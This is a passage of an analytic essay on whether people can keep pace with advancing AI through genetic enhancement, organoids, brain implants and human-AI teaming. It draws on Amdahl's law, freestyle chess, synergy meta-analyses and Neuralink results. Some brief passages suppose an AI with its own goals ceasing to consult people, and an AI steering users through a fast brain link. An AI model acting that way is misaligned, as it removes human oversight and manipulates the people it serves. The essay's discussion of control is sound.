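Supporters of genetic enhancement have responded to the objection that artificial general intelligence will come too soon for enhancement to help. The essay *FAQ* argues that nobody should be so confident that such an AI will arrive within a decade or two, and that visible progress on enhancing people might weaken the motive to build it. These are reasons to fund the research, and they would persuade someone who thinks AI might stall, but neither is a reason to expect enhanced people to outpace AI if it keeps advancing.

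Another proposal is to add brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models people competing with AI whose ability grows exponentially. In the model, implants keep people competitive only for a while, because the brain can exchange only so much information with the machine and Kitamura wants people to keep making their own decisions. After that, people have to add tissue, with or without an implant, and Kitamura assumes that good enough engineering could add it without limit.

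Growth "without limit" could still be too slow to keep pace with AI. If AI's ability doubled every year after matching people's, then ten years later a person relying on organoids would need the equivalent of more than 1,000 extra brains to keep up. That is over a tonne of living tissue, if it works as well per kilogram as a brain does. Kitamura's model contains no data on how quickly anyone could grow or connect that tissue.

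### Amdahl's law and the slowest step

The genetic example, where a fortyfold speed-up in research barely doubled the speed of the project, is a case of Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer helps less than expected. It also applies to a person joined to an AI.

Suppose a task takes a person time *T* to do alone. In the hybrid, a fraction *h* of the steps must still run at human speed, and the machine does the rest *s* times faster. The new time is *hT* + (1 − *h*)*T*/*s*, so the whole task goes faster by a factor of

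*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes and *S* approaches 1/*h*. If 1% of the steps run at human speed, the hybrid can never be more than 100 times faster than the person, however fast the machine is. The limit can be much lower, as in a chip design example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), where AI makes one stage 20 times faster. That stage originally took a fifth of the total time, so the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.25.

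Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that works 10,000 times faster than an augmented person. If *s* = 10,000 and the human does 1% of the steps (*h* = 1%), the hybrid is 99 times faster than an unaided human, but the AI alone is about 100 times faster than the hybrid. To reach even half the AI's speed, the hybrid could leave only about one step in 10,000 to the human.

But the comparison assumes that nothing else slows the AI down. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers also have to wait for experiments, and for factories to make better chips. Suppose another 1% of the steps consist of such waiting, for both the hybrid and the AI alone. However fast the machine, the AI alone could then reach at most 100 times human speed, and the hybrid at most 50. A company or a country might accept working at half the speed in return for human judgement. In pure mathematics, where there is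 little to wait for, the hybrid could be enormously slower than the AI alone.

The law also treats every human step as indispensable. Tadepalli's model of research is more flexible, because it lets people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do and lets extra AI work partly make up for a shortage of human work. With unlimited AI labour and 99% of the tasks automated, the ceiling on research is

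(1/0.01)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

times what the humans would produce alone, where *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If *σ* is 0, no substitution is possible and the ceiling is Amdahl's 100. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises it to about 130,000. That sounds like good news for hybrids, but the ceiling rises precisely because the system can make do with less from its humans.

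Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI agents. In his model, a fixed share of the decisions in a task are new enough that the AI cannot guess what the person wants. As long as that share is above zero, doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort it needs. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the AI can handle every decision, and then it drops abruptly to almost nothing.

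Liang admits that this sharp jump is the prediction most likely to be wrong. An AI that learned a person's wishes during the task would need less and less guidance. An AI with its own goals would need none, and the human steps would disappear because the AI would not consult the person, which is what critics of merging expect.

### Kurzweil and Ball on keeping up

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by linking their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and to expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. His long-standing prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is holding up well. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has already proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a hard problem about quantum computing, and moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

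The brain half is much further from its target, though its deadline has not passed. Kurzweil thinks the link needs millions to tens of millions of connections, and Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. To reach ten million by the end of 2039, the number would have to double about once a year for 13 years, in devices safe enough for healthy people.

Even if he is right about 2045, a millionfold gain might not be enough for people to keep pace with AI. It is only six steps on the scale used above, and AI would gain six steps in six years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year. People who took until 2045 would be moving at about a third of that pace. The comparison is loose, since growth in compute may well slow down and a millionfold gain in intelligence need not correspond to a millionfold gain in compute.

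Kurzweil could reply that the cloud half of the mind would run on whatever AI was available, and so would never lag. This answers the premise that augmented people could not keep pace, but the neurons in the skull would not get any faster, and nearly all of the millionfold gain would happen in the machine. Kurzweil counts the added layers as part of the person, so he counts their growth as the person's too. A critic can accept all his numbers and describe the same outcome as an AI that kept pace with other AIs and had a person attached. If the system often needs the person's thinking, the slow neurons limit its overall speed, as Amdahl's law describes, and if it rarely does, most of the critics' argument still stands.

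Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, envisions a more modest merger than Kurzweil does. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, he predicted that everyone would soon have something like a company of AI workers, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. He finds it hard to imagine how people will keep a collective grip on such a world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". He does not think this requires surgery. He expects that non-invasive devices might be enough, such as earphones that pick up the brain's electrical activity, because AI is good at extracting meaning from crude signals. Even a better user interface might be enough. He points out that writing profoundly changed people's brains without any added hardware.

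Ball's proposal would ease Amdahl's limit by letting people accomplish more in each step. He imagines an AI that reads the half-formed connections behind an essay someone wants to write and turns them into a more precise prompt than the person could write. Liang's simulation gives a rough idea of the benefit. When the AI can infer 99% of what the person wants instead of none of it, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units to 0.06, about a seventeenth of the original amount. Most of the remaining effort goes into checking the AI's work, which better inference would not remove. These figures rest on assumptions about effort, not measurements, but they suggest that closer contact with an AI could bring a large one-time gain without letting people keep accelerating indefinitely.

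Ball says that nobody knows whether such devices will let people keep pace, and that humans may lose their primacy if they do not try. He also expects those who merge to outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so", and wants the law to protect people who opt out. Part of his case is that hard limits on AI look worse to him, because they would require governments to police the spread of software everywhere, by force if necessary, or to put the world's data centres under a single authority.

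### What a pause would change

Yudkowsky and Soares want to attempt what Ball thinks is infeasible, and others have drawn up plans for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Some people in the industry want at least the option to slow down. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

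In the model above, a pause in AI progress can reverse the result. On the delayed path, augmentation starts in year 10 and people never catch accelerating AI. If AI stops for those ten years, both sides start advancing at the same time, and people lead for a little over six years. If AI stops for twenty years, people have a 20-step lead when it restarts and stay ahead for about eleven years. The second decade of pause therefore adds only about five years to the time people stay ahead after AI restarts. A pause changes the starting positions but not the growth rates, so it cannot give people a permanent lead over accelerating AI. People would have to use the time to change what happens afterwards, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented researchers to work on alignment rather than compete with AI.

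AI could also keep improving during a pause. If governments froze the world's stock of chips but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI would still gain almost five tenfold steps in a decade. In discussions of the AI 2040 plan, one critic objected that researchers would remain free to publish more efficient learning methods, and others replied that the plan does try to slow such work. A pause need not deprive biologists of useful tools, though. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI built narrowly for biotechnology might speed up augmentation.

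The length of the pause matters most for genetic enhancement. A child conceived in 2030 with the best embryo screening available would be nine or ten when the delay in AI 2040 ended. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors calls raising everyone's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a strict AI ban that lasted a century. Most people would have to accept a technology that many now find abhorrent. Yudkowsky and Soares might need only a few thousand gifted researchers, and a 30-year pause could be long enough to raise them. But the AI 2040 author worries that some of these researchers would use their abilities to build superintelligence sooner.

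## Chess teams and chatbots: combining people with stronger machines

People can already study what a person adds to a stronger machine by looking at chess, without waiting for implants or genetically enhanced children. Chess players began teaming up with computers in 1998, when the best people and the best programs were about equally strong, and continued as the programs became much stronger. Their games are the longest record of how the person's contribution changes as the machine improves.

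### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov under rules that let both players use a chess program during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that the programs guarded against blunders, which left the players free to concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

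In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who had help from computers and another strong player. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) puts some of the grandmasters in the event 1,000 rating points above the winners. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

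Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and could even beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each player then studied different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two programs whose tendencies they knew well. In the third game of the final, the only one that wasn't drawn, nearly every program recommended a pawn move on move 23. The winners moved their queen instead, because their opponent, Dobrov, would then have to move his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They had also guessed which opening he would go into, and Stephen, one of the winners, had already tried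 it in hundreds of games.

A single tournament with a four-game final proves little, but the series went on until 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that teams of people and machines consistently won its eight events, although programs could already beat any human. But computers playing alone were getting closer. In the qualifier for the sixth event, a 32-processor computer with no human partner came first in a field of 112 (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The winner of that final, Vasik Rajlich, knew his machine better than almost anyone because he had written Rybka, one of the strongest programs of the time. He played with his wife Iweta, an international master.

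The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later measured the quality of the moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using a newer program, Stockfish 4. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers in computer-only events of the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by how small their errors were. Some freestyle entries were computers playing alone, which blurs the comparison. The results still suggest that the human contribution in those years was real but already modest.

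### What a chess player can add now

A team benefits from its weaker member only if somebody can tell when the weaker member is right. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how hard that is by building teams from Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateur players, and Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The teams played against a version of Stockfish, and a score of 1 would mean winning every game.

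When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. A much stronger chess program as manager raised the team's score to 0.50 at best. That program could have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself, but it judged each move as if it would also play all the later ones, and its weaker partners could not follow up on the moves it chose. A manager with no chess training, which had used results to learn where each partner tended to do better, reached 0.54. An "oracle" that could play out both suggestions against an exact copy of the opponent reached 0.80.

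Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. The two realistic managers still produced a benefit when the gap was smallest, but none in the two more unequal teams. The oracle continued to produce a considerable benefit by choosing the weaker player's move only rarely. Part of its success came from knowing exactly how the opponent would reply, which no real partner could know. But the result counts against the unqualified version of the contribution premise, that a far weaker part adds nothing, because the weaker player still had a few valuable moves to offer, even though the realistic managers could not pick them out.

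In correspondence chess, players may use any program and take days over a move, so the slowness of the human partner, which limits a hybrid under Amdahl's law, hardly matters. Jon Edwards won the 32nd correspondence world championship, which ended in 2022. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes a 2017 game that he won with a new twelfth move, which programs and people had both overlooked because at first glance it seems to lose a piece. By the time of his world final, the programs had improved so much that he was reduced to slow manoeuvring. In one game he had a four-step plan to force an enemy pawn down the board, and the second step took about 40 moves. The third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another way, but the game was still drawn.

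Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in that final was won in the ordinary way.

In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd world championship final. All ten wins resulted from a player's sudden death, and ten people now share the title. Tani (2026) reports that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws. According to Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws, and organisers are trying out a scoring system that gives more credit for some draws than for others.

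The draws do not prove that the players contribute nothing. Everyone in these events has a program, so the events don't compare a person and a program with a program alone. Perfect play also probably leads to a draw, which would keep a better team from winning. Still, the finalists differ in talent and effort, and if those differences mattered much, someone should occasionally win a game.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe a human working with a far stronger chess program as an "asymmetric error channel", because someone who overrules the program has few chances to improve its move and many to spoil it. They think people can still be valuable at a higher level, and they cite research that followed the same players through ordinary, mixed and computer-only tournaments. Once good programs were involved, chess skill predicted results less well,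 and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning programs became important. This role may not be permanent, since an AI could learn to configure chess programs too.

### Experiments outside chess

A person can gain from working with an AI even if the AI would have done better without them. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, where the pair beats the person alone, from synergy, where the pair also beats the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone matters most for the contribution premise.

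*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the person, the AI and the pair at the same task. It put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. On average, pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone.

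The average combines gains and losses. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One of the studies used the same design for three tasks and got opposite results on two of them. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pairs 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the pairs 69%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

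Most of those experiments involved older AI systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. This time AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of their work. Across 420 papers, pairs of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 70% of unaided people. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, the pairs fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better partner, or 0.20 with outlying experiments removed.

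Better AI has therefore not produced synergy on average. The two analyses do not establish that pairs are getting worse, because they cover different tasks and their margins of error overlap. The newer one also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by the time it was published.

Results vary so much between experiments that the design of the pair must matter a great deal. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead, not proof of cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the earlier experiments and found synergy where people received both the AI's explanations and feedback on whether the answers had been right. Explanations without feedback were associated with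 worse performance. People apparently need to see an AI succeed and fail before its explanations help them.

Adding people can also lower a team's performance if nothing coordinates them, as *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found in 1,482 sessions with simulated people. It helped to give teams a shared memory and require a named member to approve certain actions, especially in teams of three. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that teams with AI did best in a field experiment with Procter & Gamble employees. But the experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it is evidence only for augmentation.

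### When a person's corrections help

Simple arithmetic explains why a person who improves a mediocre AI may damage an excellent one. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The pair is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only if

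*s* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person corrects 80% of its errors, the person must spoil less than 0.8 × 0.05/0.95, or about 4.2%, of its right answers for the pair to do better than the AI alone. In 1,000 answers, the person corrects 40 of the 50 errors, so they must spoil fewer than 40 of the 950 right answers. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit falls to about 0.08%. In 10,000 answers, the person corrects eight of the ten errors and can spoil at most seven of the 9,990 right answers.

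The table follows a person who always corrects 80% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers, with counts per 10,000 answers.

| Accuracy of AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy of pair | Limit on spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 190 | 97.1% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 80 | 198 | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 200 | 98.0% | 0.08% |

The pair keeps improving as the AI improves, so a person who remembers its earlier results may well feel that the partnership is going better than ever. But once the AI's accuracy passes about 97.6%, the AI alone is more accurate than the pair.

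By the same formula, people in the 2024 analysis's bird task must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to lift accuracy from 73% to 90%. In the hotel-review task, they must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its errors.

Keeping *c* at 80% is generous to the person, since the errors of a very good AI are likely to be hard to catch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people and machines may make the same mistakes because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If the AI were 99.9% accurate and the person caught only a fifth of its errors, the limit on spoiling would be 0.02%.

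But a person doesn't have to review every answer. Suppose the 99.9% AI marks 100 of its 10,000 answers as doubtful, and these contain five of its ten errors. Within that group it is right 95% of the time, so the limit is back at 4.2%. The benefit is at most four answers in 10,000, but that can matter if they concern a reactor or a heart operation. Some errors are also more harmful than others. If an AI's error means approving a dangerous drug and a person's error only delays a safe one, the AI's error might be 100 times worse. A person reviewing every answer could then spoil up to 8% of the right ones and still do more good than harm.

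This arithmetic supports the contribution premise for one job, checking answers that the AI is better at finding. An early article in The Conversation predicted, much as Yampolskiy did later, that there would be less and less reason to include people in such systems, and that looks right for checking.

But the example assumes that each question has a right answer that does not depend on the person. If the question is which of two cities someone would rather live in, their preference determines the right answer. People also know facts that no one has recorded, such as where they feel pain. Some decisions also need the person's consent, so a surgeon who could predict with 99.9% accuracy that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask.

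An AI might learn to predict people's preferences and use sensors to gather facts, so it could come to rely on people less for both. Consent is harder to replace, because predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting their consent. Goals, facts and consent are all good reasons for an AI to keep consulting people, so a weaker partner does have something to offer. But, as with the taxi passenger, they don't show that the person is part of the same mind as the machine.

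### Whether the merge has already begun

Altman's 2017 essay, *The Merge*, defines merging much more loosely. He believed the merge had started several years earlier, with phones telling people what to do, social media feeds determining how they feel and search engines deciding what they think. He wrote that it might continue with electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

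The best philosophical support for this idea is *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

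Clark and Chalmers did not think that every reference book qualifies as part of its user's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him and consults it whenever it is relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry earlier, and it is in the notebook because he did, though they were unsure whether this last condition was necessary.

A chatbot on a phone can meet the conditions about access, and some users trust it as readily as Otto trusts his notes. The condition about past acceptance is harder to meet. If a chatbot stores what its user has told it and brings it up later, that record is much like Otto's notebook. But the user can't have already accepted a new answer, because they have never seen it before. The theory therefore fits a chatbot's record of its user better than it fits the ability that makes the chatbot powerful, which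 is working out something new.

Clark and Chalmers thought that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs might play the notebook's role for the other. This would depend on reliance rather than affection, so a friend might play that role too. But friends are often valuable because they disagree, and someone who weighs a friend's opinion before accepting it is not treating it as a memory.

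The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, on Clark's theory, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that thoughts, unlike marks on paper, have meaning without people having to agree on it. Clark replied that a single neuron does not think either, and that something is part of a mind because of what it does in the whole system.

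The objection changes when the tool is a capable AI, because it is easier to believe that an AI is thinking than that a pencil is, but harder to believe that the thinking is the user's. The same model may be answering a million other people at the same time, and it would keep working if this user never came back. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) draw a related distinction between tools and enhancements. On the usual view, a calculator helps someone reach the right result without making them better at mathematics, because it does the mathematics for them. Erler and Müller note that the extended mind theory might challenge that view.

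Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, they show only how a device could become part of a person's mind. Otto does nearly all the thinking and uses his notebook to store a few facts. If a person were combined with a far more capable AI, the AI would do nearly all the thinking. By the same reasoning, if the AI relied on the person for certain facts, as Otto relies on his notebook, the person might be part of the AI's memory. The person would then have a function in a larger mind, but not the role that people who want to merge hope for.

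Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 article in Nature Communications. He argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems from brains and tools, and that fears about AI making people stupid resemble Plato's worry about writing. He gives the example of the board game Go, where human players began to make more original moves after superhuman programs appeared, and not just by copying the programs. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a similar case in chess, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. In both cases people kept what they had learned when they no longer had the machine, so the AI augmented their minds without having to become part of them.

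Clark wants people who extend their minds with AI to learn which systems to trust, for what and when, as a kind of mental hygiene. This is in tension with the example of Otto, whose notebook became part of his mind partly because he trusted it without question. A user who checks everything a chatbot says is safer, but has a weaker claim to have merged with it.

### Who steers the pair

The evidence on trust is not encouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 45% for the most experienced radiologists and as low as 20% for others. In the formula above, this means they spoiled about a fifth of the right answers and corrected at most 45% of the wrong ones. At those rates,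 even the most experienced radiologists could improve only on an AI that was right less than about 69% of the time.

A better AI can make people less careful. The same paper reports a 2022 study in which recruiters read résumés less closely and judged them less accurately when they had a high-quality AI than when they had a deliberately imperfect one. Neither experiment tested the chatbots of 2026, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to become more vigilant as errors become rarer.

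If a person accepts every answer the AI gives, *c* and *s* are both zero, and the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. Once the AI is good enough, most people can't do better than that. An employer who cares only about accuracy will therefore want the person to stop interfering, and the person who complies may still sign every decision without affecting any of them. A hospital could truthfully report that a doctor had approved each diagnosis, even though the doctor had changed none of them.

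Some philosophers have tried to design AI advisers that leave the person in charge, since accuracy need not be the only aim. Erler and Müller describe one proposed adviser that works out what a user should do from the user's own stated values. In another proposal, the AI only asks questions, as Socrates did, so that the user thinks harder. The questioning version protects the user's judgement better but gives up much of the speed and convenience that make people want an AI's advice. Erler and Müller also warn that the company selling an adviser might design it to nudge users towards whatever suits the company.

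In *The Merge*, Altman hopes for more than a fair division of control. He expects conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, so he wants "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. The amateurs who won in 2005 didn't have to worry about conflict with their programs, which could misjudge a position but were built only to find good moves.

The technologies Altman cites as proof that the merge has begun differ from a chess player's computer teammate. He writes that their algorithms optimise for goals their creators set, that he finds it very hard to resist what they steer him to do, and that he was badly addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop. By his own account, then, he was already closely joined to systems that served their creators' goals rather than his.

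## Neuralink and the limits of a brain implant

Elon Musk considers the main obstacle to merging with AI to be the slow exchange through a screen, where a person has to type every question and read every answer. He made this case in a September 2016 interview for the start-up investor Y Combinator (Altman, 2016, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). He called the phones, computers and applications that people already rely on a "digital tertiary self" and argued that its connection to the cortex has too little bandwidth, the amount of information carried per second (transcript in Muskwords, *Elon Musk*). With a fast enough link, a person and an AI would in effect become one being, which Musk calls an "AI-human symbiote" (quoted in Inverse).

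Musk offered this as a way to ease the problem of controlling AI. He worried that one company or a few individuals would control advanced AI, or that a dictator would steal it. He reasoned that if anyone who wanted a link could have one, people would collectively be the AI and would not need to control it from outside. A few months later, in Dubai, he said the merger was "mostly about bandwidth", particularly output (Fortune, 2017). Output is slower than input because a screen can show a whole page at once, but the reader has to type a reply one letter at a time.

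The argument that a fast link would make AI safe is weak. Bandwidth does not determine whether the person or the AI is in control, and a fast link into people's brains would be very useful to an AI that was trying to steer them. The link also would not stop anyone from running a separate AI that is not connected to people. Researchers can test the argument's other two claims, which are that the connection is what slows people down and that a faster one would transmit more of their thinking.

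### How an implant reads intentions

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode close to a neuron can pick up. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads. The implant sits in the skull and sends its recordings wirelessly to an app, which must infer what the user is trying to do.

Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the user tries to move a hand to the right and 10 times when they try to move it to the left. A second neuron does the opposite. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives +20 for right and −20 for left, which the app can turn into cursor speed. Real neurons are noisier and respond to mixtures of directions, so a simple decoder adds up the evidence from all of them:

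*v* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*),

where *v* is the cursor's speed in one direction, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the firing rate of neuron *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>* is its resting rate and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight the decoder gives it. To find the weights, the software asks the user to follow a target, so that it knows what they intended while it records. Modern decoders replace the sum with a neural network, but the principle is much the same. The decoder does not have to understand a thought. It only needs the same attempted movement to produce roughly the same activity each time, which is why most of these implants record from the motor cortex.

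Speech implants work because talking is also a movement. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a system that Casey Harrell used at home. Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he tries to talk, electrodes sense activity in his motor cortex and the device translates it into words. He wrote his half of *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card) by trying to speak and to move a cursor, although the signals no longer reach his muscles.

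Keeping the signals usable is hard. About a month after Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant, the device lost much of its function because 85% of its threads had moved out of position, according to Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*. Neuralink then changed its methods, but Musk estimated that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second user were providing signals (Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). The signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who came after Arbaugh, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026).

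Even when the threads stay in place, the recorded activity drifts, and a decoder that worked well may work badly within days. Neuralink's users spent an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) describes how the company reduced that time by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them not labeled with what the user was trying to do. The model learns which patterns recur and turns the drifting signals into a steadier form for the decoder. Some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after it was calibrated.

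### Results by late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink has had more than 30 participants so far, according to the announcement as reported in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the implant is still experimental. Neuralink has tested it on people with serious neurological conditions, not on healthy people who want to keep up with AI.

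Neuralink's best cursor result is 11.32 bits per second, which a participant known as P15 achieved in 2026. On a grid of 64 equally likely squares, where each choice carries six bits, that would be nearly two correct squares a second. The previous Neuralink record was 10.39, and the company puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10. Chip.pl warns against comparing such rates across laboratories, because they use different tasks and count the bits differently. Neuralink has also built a "teleporting" cursor that predicts the target and jumps to it, a small step towards an interface designed for the brain rather than one that imitates a hand.

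Speech is further from the natural rate. In the first week of using Neuralink's speech implant, one participant produced 75 English words a minute with 5.8% errors, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. Words can be converted into bits by taking an average word as five characters and a character as one bit. One bit is enough because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. The participant's rate was then

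75 × 5 × 1 / 60 = 6.25 bits per second,

or about 6, before any deduction for errors.

In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant with ALS who cannot speak, and built eight prototype features with him. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes one that let him phone people in a voice generated from his brain activity. Another connected the implant to Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. Neuralink presents the agent as a first example of what a faster link between brain and machine would make possible.

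The agent is also a reason to doubt that people need a faster link. "Book a table for two at eight" has 29 characters, so it conveys about 29 bits, and the participant could send it in about five seconds at 6 bits per second. The agent might then click and type for several minutes. As with de Garis's hand-held machine, a few bits can direct much more work, but Grok makes the choices the instruction leaves out, such as which restaurant to book.

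### Merge Labs and the whole brain

Sam Altman has backed a different way to widen the link between brain and computer. He co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Another founder, Alex Blania, says the founders consulted many scientists and concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect signals only from the neurons next to them. Deeper electrodes can do more damage, and the resulting scars weaken the signal.

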